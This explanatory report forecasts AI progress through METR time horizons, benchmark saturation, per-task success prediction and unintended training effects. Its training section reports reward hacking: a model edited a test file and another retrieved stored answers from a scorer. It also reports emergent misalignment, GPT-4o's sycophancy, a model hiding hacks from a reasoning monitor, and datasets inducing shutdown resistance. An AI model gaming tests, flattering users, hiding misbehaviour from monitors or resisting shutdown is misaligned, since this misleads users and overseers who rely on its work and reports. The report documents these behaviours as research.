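Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Counting doublings converts this rate into a date. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 minutes, or about 22 times as long, so reaching it would take log₂ 22, or about 4.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it in 31 months, in November 2027. At four months per doubling, they would reach it in 18 months, in October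 2026.

The faster rate turned out to be right. METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubled roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier 2026 readings in this table come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

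| Model | METR's measurement published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

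A working month is four times as long as a working week, so it is two doublings beyond a week. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, models will reach it in the first half of 2027. Kwa and colleagues, using the slower rate, had expected it within five years of March 2025.

### Where the trend is weak

The later entries in the table are much less certain than the first. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), used 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks, but for these METR had to rely on estimates of how long a person would take. The full title also describes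 the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would shift dates by only a little over four months at the current rate, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

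Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may also not always increase its difficulty for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who fitted a line while models were crossing the flat stretch would have overestimated how fast they were improving.

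The biggest problem for forecasters is that the pace changes. METR's January revision gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, but 131 or 89 days for more recent models only. The choice of rate affects a forecast date more than any of the measurement errors above. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, argued that the fast rate was temporary because developers had been moving a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once that share was already large. The argument is reasonable, but a 3.6-month doubling time is still a tenfold increase per year, so the slowdown had not shown up by November.

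Progress could also speed up further if AI does more of the research. METR looked for signs of this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

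The concept of a time horizon may stop making sense for very long tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR raises this possibility in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely split projects that would take one person a year. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and pass work to one another, they might be able to handle projects of almost any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

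### How forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts about AI, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). These are famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median estimate of 60% by 2040.

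About a year after the forecast, Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The panel was probably too cautious. If the yearly chance were constant, its forecast of 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year, although a single early success doesn't refute the forecast. The panel's members were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, and few of them would have had special knowledge of research mathematics.

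A crowd forecast of METR's measure was also too low. In October 2025, traders in an online prediction market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, bet on the longest 50% horizon of any model released by the end of August 2026. Their median forecast was between 8 and 12 hours, and they gave about a 22% chance to 16 hours or more. By May 2026, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

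Cotra made a similar forecast for the end of 2026. In January her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied just under 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a month later, she raised her guess to more than 100. The November measurement of about a working week suggests that her first forecast was too low and her revised one too high, though METR had changed its tasks by then and the year was not over.

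Expertise in a subject does not seem to guarantee better forecasts about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, did about equally well overall.

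Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalls seeing fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted a score of 85% by August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was about 75%. When the AI Futures Project later graded its predictions for 2025, its forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research did badly because it was too high.

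By November 2026, Mowshowitz thought that events had overtaken the *AI 2027* scenario, with research at Anthropic speeding up several months sooner than it had described. Naam (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google found. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long.

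These two judgements can both be partly right. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, while work inside a company depends on context and on judgements that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks of the second kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Forecasts of performance on checkable tasks have mostly underestimated progress since 2025, while forecasts that treat those results as a measure of everyday work have overestimated it.

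### How a test stops measuring

A benchmark is useful for drawing a trend only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best models went from getting almost everything wrong to getting almost everything right in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each of which took several weeks of work. *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

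The people closest to the test did not expect this. Epoch had said on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The mathematician Terence Tao had looked at an earlier set, one level easier than Tier 4, and thought AI might not solve the hardest of those problems for several years. Neither Epoch nor Tao gave probabilities, so their remarks about difficulty can't be scored like the market's forecast, but they show that expert mathematicians had a poor sense of how quickly AI would improve.

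Extrapolating from a trend would also have been unreliable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5, scored 13%, but a trend drawn from 5% and 13% would have rested on a handful of solved problems. The test also contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7 more, so even a mathematician who made no mistakes might have scored well below 100% on the original version.

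Once a model scores 97.6% on a test, the test can show almost nothing about how much better the next model is. Epoch has since released a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave each model a budget of $300 per problem to attempt 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The best scores are therefore close to the maximum on the old test and close to zero on the new one, so neither gives forecasters much of a trend to extrapolate.

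### What a planner can use

For software tasks with a clear goal, the record supports planning around a date that could be wrong by a year or so. In April 2025, the two plausible doubling times gave dates 13 months apart for when AI systems would be able to complete week-long tasks, and the earlier date was right. Someone preparing safeguards should probably plan for the faster rate, since being ready early usually does less harm than being late.

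It is harder to forecast when dangerous skills will arrive. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its single time-horizon figure combines all three. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model's horizon for troubleshooting biology experiments is a hundredth of its horizon for software. That gap is 6.6 doublings, so biology would be two years behind at a 3.6-month doubling time and almost four years behind at seven months. Without a separate series of measurements for biology, a planner cannot know whether the gap is a factor of 100 or 10, or whether it exists at all.

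## Predicting which tasks a trained model will get right

A hospital that wants an AI model to summarise referral letters needs to know whether the model will summarise the next letter correctly. The hospital can test a trained model as much as it likes, but not on letters that nobody has written yet. Researchers can now make useful predictions about whether a model will get a single task right, but the predictions become less accurate when the task is unlike those in the tests.

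### What an average score leaves out

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model to a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict the result at any height. Knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts is much less useful, because the bars may have been low. A benchmark score has the same weakness, and it also gives the same forecast for every question. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six self-driving systems that all averaged 62.5%.

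Average scores can hide large differences between types of problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best models owed their high overall scores mostly to the easy types. On one harder type, De Bruijn problems, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 got everything right, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%, GPT-5 53% and Gemini 3 20%. A customer who expected Gemini 3.1 to share Gemini 3's weakness on these problems would have been wrong.

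A model may also follow an instruction but fail when its details change slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score, which requires success on ten closely similar prompts. For instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. If failures were random, the stricter scores would have been about 66% and 16%. The failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks, a pattern that can help in predicting them.

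Some failures have little to do with the question. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models as tools for medical assessment, ran 12 models three times each. Several made no mistakes on the runs they finished but failed completely on another, so a single run could have ranked them among the best.

### Where human intuition goes wrong

People expect anyone who can solve a hard problem to solve an easy one. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and text-editing tasks, each worded in 15 ways. They rated difficulty by asking volunteers what share of people would fail, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning the model gave no real answer.

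Models tended to make more errors on items that people found harder, but with few exceptions they also made errors on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

The larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones, because they seldom declined to answer. Human checkers often accepted wrong answers, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

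These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Some current models decline to answer much more often. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, measures a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. Zhou and colleagues used the same ratio. The lowest rate on the company's leaderboard is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, so they decline 96% of the time when they don't give the right answer.

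*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the company's test, which penalises wrong guesses, and argues that most benchmarks reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence during post-training. A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. The third-lowest rate, 8%, is from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist. The largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models made up answers far more often than some smaller ones.

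Whether current models still fail at tasks that people find easy depends on the kind of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 puzzles and finds a correlation of 0.67 between their scores on each puzzle. People scored 85% on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 49% on those that at least three quarters failed. For deliberately confusing computer code, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports weaker correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for four small reasoning models, and almost no correlation for models without reasoning training.

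Intuition is a poor guide to which visual tasks a model will get right. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or following a rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, even though Fable 5 led most rankings for reasoning and coding. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

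### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

To predict success by comparing a model's ability with a task's difficulty, a forecaster needs to measure the difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it contains. The amount of work has its own scale because ten easy sums leave more room for error than one, but require no more skill at arithmetic.

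Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The levels are roughly logarithmic. A group of 1,000 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets a level 3 task right, and a level 4 task would need a group of 10,000 for the same chance. The researchers wrote instructions with examples for every level and had GPT-4o use them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

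Next, they ran each model on all the questions and plotted its success against the level of demand on each scale. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A question can be hard for several reasons at once, so to measure success at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they used only questions with no other demand above 3.

The last step compares the two profiles. The supplement to the version in *Nature*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), lists the demands of a question about a 58-year-old man. The table compares five of these demands with the abilities of an imaginary model.

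| Scale | Demand of the question | Ability of the model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Natural sciences | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 3.0 | not needed |

The model's average ability here is 3.9 and the average demand is 2.8, so the averages suggest success. But the profile shows that the model's knowledge of applied science is below what the task demands, which predicts failure and identifies what would have to improve.

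Comparing profiles by eye gives only a rough forecast, so for the forecasts they measured, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor uses the 18 ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the probability that the model will succeed. They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

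| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The stated probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with a typical gap of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and a large Llama model. This is close to the AUROC for these models on familiar tasks in the 2025 paper, so it probably should not be read as the share of correct forecasts on unfamiliar tasks.

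An AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. That is good enough to decide which letters a person should check first, but weak grounds for trusting a model with a dangerous job. The forecasts also lost more accuracy on new benchmarks for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's reasoning model o1. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers think this is partly because the tests contained too few questions hard enough for the best models. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the method needs harder questions to keep working. Some error would remain even then, since models sometimes guess correctly, remember a test question from training or answer differently on a second try.

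### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues applied the idea to jobs. Rating every task in a workplace would have taken too long, so they asked 410 employees to choose the five capabilities most important to each of their main activities and divide 100 points among those five. They then profiled six Google and OpenAI systems using about 19,500 test questions. The systems were generally strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and reasoning about objects.

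Their suitability score is a weighted geometric mean of a system's capability levels, with weights taken from the employees' points. If a job depends equally on two capabilities, a system with levels of 9 and 1 scores √(9 × 1) = 3, the same as a system with levels of 3 and 3. But if the job needs at least level 2 in both, only the second system can do it.

Prunty and colleagues offer the score as a way to choose what to try out, not as a probability of success. They tested the method on simulated systems that followed the same assumptions as their analysis. The test shows that the calculations can recover a known profile, but not that a high score predicts good work in a real office.

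### Asking the model itself

Asking the model how likely it is to succeed takes fewer resources. The answer is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which its estimate is 80%.

Asking a model general questions about its ability is a poor way to predict its performance. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour. For capability, the correlation was 0.06, rising to 0.43 when the models saw the actual test items. The average result of other models had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's measured capability, so a buyer would apparently learn more from those results than from the model's own account of itself.

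Training models to state their confidence more accurately may make them less likely to answer correctly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a run that rewarded a small model for both correct answers and good calibration. The model's Brier score on competition mathematics generally improved during the run, while its accuracy peaked early and then declined. A model can get a better (lower) Brier score while solving far fewer problems. For example, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25, while one that is right a tenth of the time and always states 10% scores 0.09. Buyers therefore need to see accuracy as well as calibration.

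### Why a failed test settles little

All these methods start from test results, but a test may not show everything a model can do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. For example, researchers discovered only after GPT-3's release how much it improved, with no change to its weights, when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Zhou and colleagues also found that the original GPT-3 could do some easy tasks only with carefully chosen prompts.

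The gains can be large:

- **Tools.** On the visual puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, the best model without tools scored 10.6%. Three coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.
- **Thinking time.** In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tight limits on the length of the reasoning cut the strongest models' odds of a correct answer by a factor of 12.5. For a model that would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that means falling to about 11%. More thinking barely helped on the visual puzzles, so the gain depends on the task.
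- **Further training.** On the questions that Zhou and colleagues rated, OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 16% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 41%. The first had no training in following instructions and often repeated the question instead of answering it. The two models may differ in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Even with a fixed set-up, a few failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of visual puzzle, but each type had only five examples. A model with a 45% chance of solving each example would still fail all five about 5% of the time. A larger test would give a more precise estimate of the model's success rate with the same prompt, tools and time limit, but would not measure how well it could do with different ones.

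A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails one attempt may still be able to do it. For instance, nobody reported that GPT-6 Astra could read network weights until outside researchers tried it. A developer who says that a model lacks a dangerous ability should therefore state which prompts and tools the testers used, how long they let the model work and whether they trained it further. A regulator can then judge whether a determined user has the resources to try harder than the testers did.

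## Training that changes behaviour in ways nobody intended

Further training meant to improve a model's skills or manners sometimes changes its behaviour in ways its developers did not foresee. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, give the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained partly on examples of business skills. The examples looked like ordinary training data but made Claude more dishonest, an effect discovered only after the model's release.

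### Why one reward can teach different things

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each response, and the algorithm that adjusts the weights works only with that score. If two dispositions earn the same score on the training tasks, the score gives no advantage to the one the developer intended.

*Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, published in ICLR Blogposts, describes a simple case from a video game. Researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was on the right in every training level. Going to the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward, and the program learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the program missed it.

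Two models can score the same on their training tasks and still behave very differently on new ones. A developer cannot distinguish them by their training scores and needs to test them on a task where they behave differently. To choose that task, the developer must already suspect the difference.

Training sometimes rewards an unwanted tendency more than the intended one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a programming task, edited the test file so that every test passed. OpenAI's o3 accessed the scoring program and retrieved answers stored there. This behaviour is called reward hacking, and training will reinforce it if the grader doesn't detect it.

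Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples, leaves a similar ambiguity. Many kinds of author could have written the same examples, and the developer does not specify which kind the model should resemble.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write programs with security holes without warning the user. The training unexpectedly also changed the model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

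*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the researchers trained on the same code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code cannot be its whole cause.

The leading explanation is the "persona selection model", which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who silently hands over insecure code is more likely to be malicious than competent and helpful, so training on such code moves the model towards malicious characters. A teacher of computer security has a good reason to write the same code, which would explain the control result.

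Experiments on models' internals support this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Adjusting a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

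The size of the effect varies widely. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was half insecure code. Its "evil" score was only about 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. When they trained on just the most influential examples from that mixture, the score was about ten times higher. A developer who tried the full mixture on a small model could easily have concluded that the mixture was harmless.

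Training data can cause misalignment without containing anything hostile. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Training on the mildest errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the worst led to misaligned answers on more than 60%. The pattern also held for trivia, cooking and sports. For example, a mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training, the models stated the false answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

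### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an ordinary attempt to improve ChatGPT, unlike the experiment that produced emergent misalignment, which used deliberately bad data. OpenAI gives its account of the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI combined several intended improvements in one model update, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI expected the combined update to be fairly subtle. But the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

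OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Two changes can each be safe alone but unsafe in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two, with a starting weight of 0.70 on the main reward. Each of the two changes lowers that weight by 0.15.

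| Changes made | Weight on main reward | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Either one alone | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A team testing each change separately would find that honesty still earns more. With both changes, training starts to favour flattery.

Before the update's release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

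OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, but said it "can't predict every issue."

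A few people had noticed something and OpenAI overruled them, so the failure was partly one of judgement. But their unease was too vague to count as a forecast. Users' approval was also poor evidence, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model. OpenAI was using much the same signal to train the model and to check it.

### Google's misapplied penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to reduce shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

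*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Google analysed the run afterwards to estimate what such pressure does. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

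Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the model would take 126 at the end and mention 80. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved.

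In a comparable Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. Baker and colleagues had already found in 2025 that penalising visible misbehaviour during training on programming tasks can lead a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Anyone who knew that result and knew where the penalty applied could have predicted the direction of the change, though probably not its size. But Google had applied the penalty by accident, so nobody knew enough to predict it.

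### Scoring data before training

If developers could predict how training data would change a model, they could remove the harmful parts before training. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are one way to attempt this prediction. They use a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, researchers prompt a model to show a trait such as malice, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and compare the activations. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents the trait.

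To score a training example with question x and answer y, they also need y′, the answer the model would have given without training:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) is the model's activation on that question and answer, and the dot product measures how far the difference points along v. A high score means the example would push the model towards the trait. The formula uses a difference because the model learns little from an example if it already answers that way.

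Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by mixing good and bad examples in equal parts, removing the highest-scoring ones and retraining the model. Scores based on persona vectors worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were much less reliable for mathematical errors, which look nothing like questions about malice. A faster version that leaves out a(x, y′) sometimes failed completely. The more robust methods, which calculate how each example would change the model's weights, took about 20 times as long as the fast version.

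The fast version did better on a real dataset of conversations. Training a model on the whole dataset raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5% produced the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

In a harder case, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts about which a model was highly confident and wrote two sets of training data asserting the opposite of each. One set only stated the false claim, while the other described a world in which the claim was true and had consequences. The bare statements caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but persona vectors gave both sets similar scores. The scores indicated that the data was false, but not how much misalignment it would cause. A commercial safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets. The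 same filter, and a language model asked to judge harm, caught between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

A model's belief in the training answers before training was a better warning sign. The less it believed them, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation above 0.8 in each of the four subjects when misalignment was measured with Betley's questions. A developer can measure that belief in advance, but the evidence comes from a few kinds of deliberately false data, and the measurement would not have helped with GPT-4o.

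### Asking people and models for a forecast

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading language models could reliably predict unintended behaviour by reading training data. Two larger tests later that year quantified this difficulty.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a forecaster to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. They found the right answers by fine-tuning the models and comparing how often each one picked the bad option on 200 multiple-choice questions before and after. They built the forecaster from results on 12 weaker models and tested it on 5 stronger ones, with datasets not used to build it. A developer is in a similar position before training a new model.

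Language models that only read a sample of the data did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a test where half the cases showed the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 48.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 51.0%. Models asked to forecast the effect on themselves did slightly worse than chance.

In the researchers' own system, a language model inspects the data and rates how coherently the data pushes towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how often the untrained model already shows it, but relies almost entirely on the breadth rating. The system had an AUROC of 0.80 and was right 69.7% of the time. About 22% of the test cases showed the failure, and the system's Brier score of 0.134 was modestly better than the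 roughly 0.172 a forecaster would have scored by saying 22% every time.

Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real set of conversations. Models trained on the cleaned data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but their advantage in long, open-ended conversations was too small to distinguish from noise.

Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find training data whose effects are hard to guess. It produced 6,575 small datasets, each of which changed a model's behaviour in one of eight ways, such as making it resist shutdown or condone drunk driving, while reading as much like normal training data as possible. One contained everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

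They showed some of these datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for 67% of the datasets. Giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers' score. When only the behaviour each dataset was built to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

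GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the test by Ye and colleagues but no better than chance in the test by Chen and colleagues, probably because the questions were different. Ye and colleagues told the model that the data had an effect and asked it to choose from a list, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether there would be an effect, which is what a developer needs to know about a new dataset.

### Which effects became predictable

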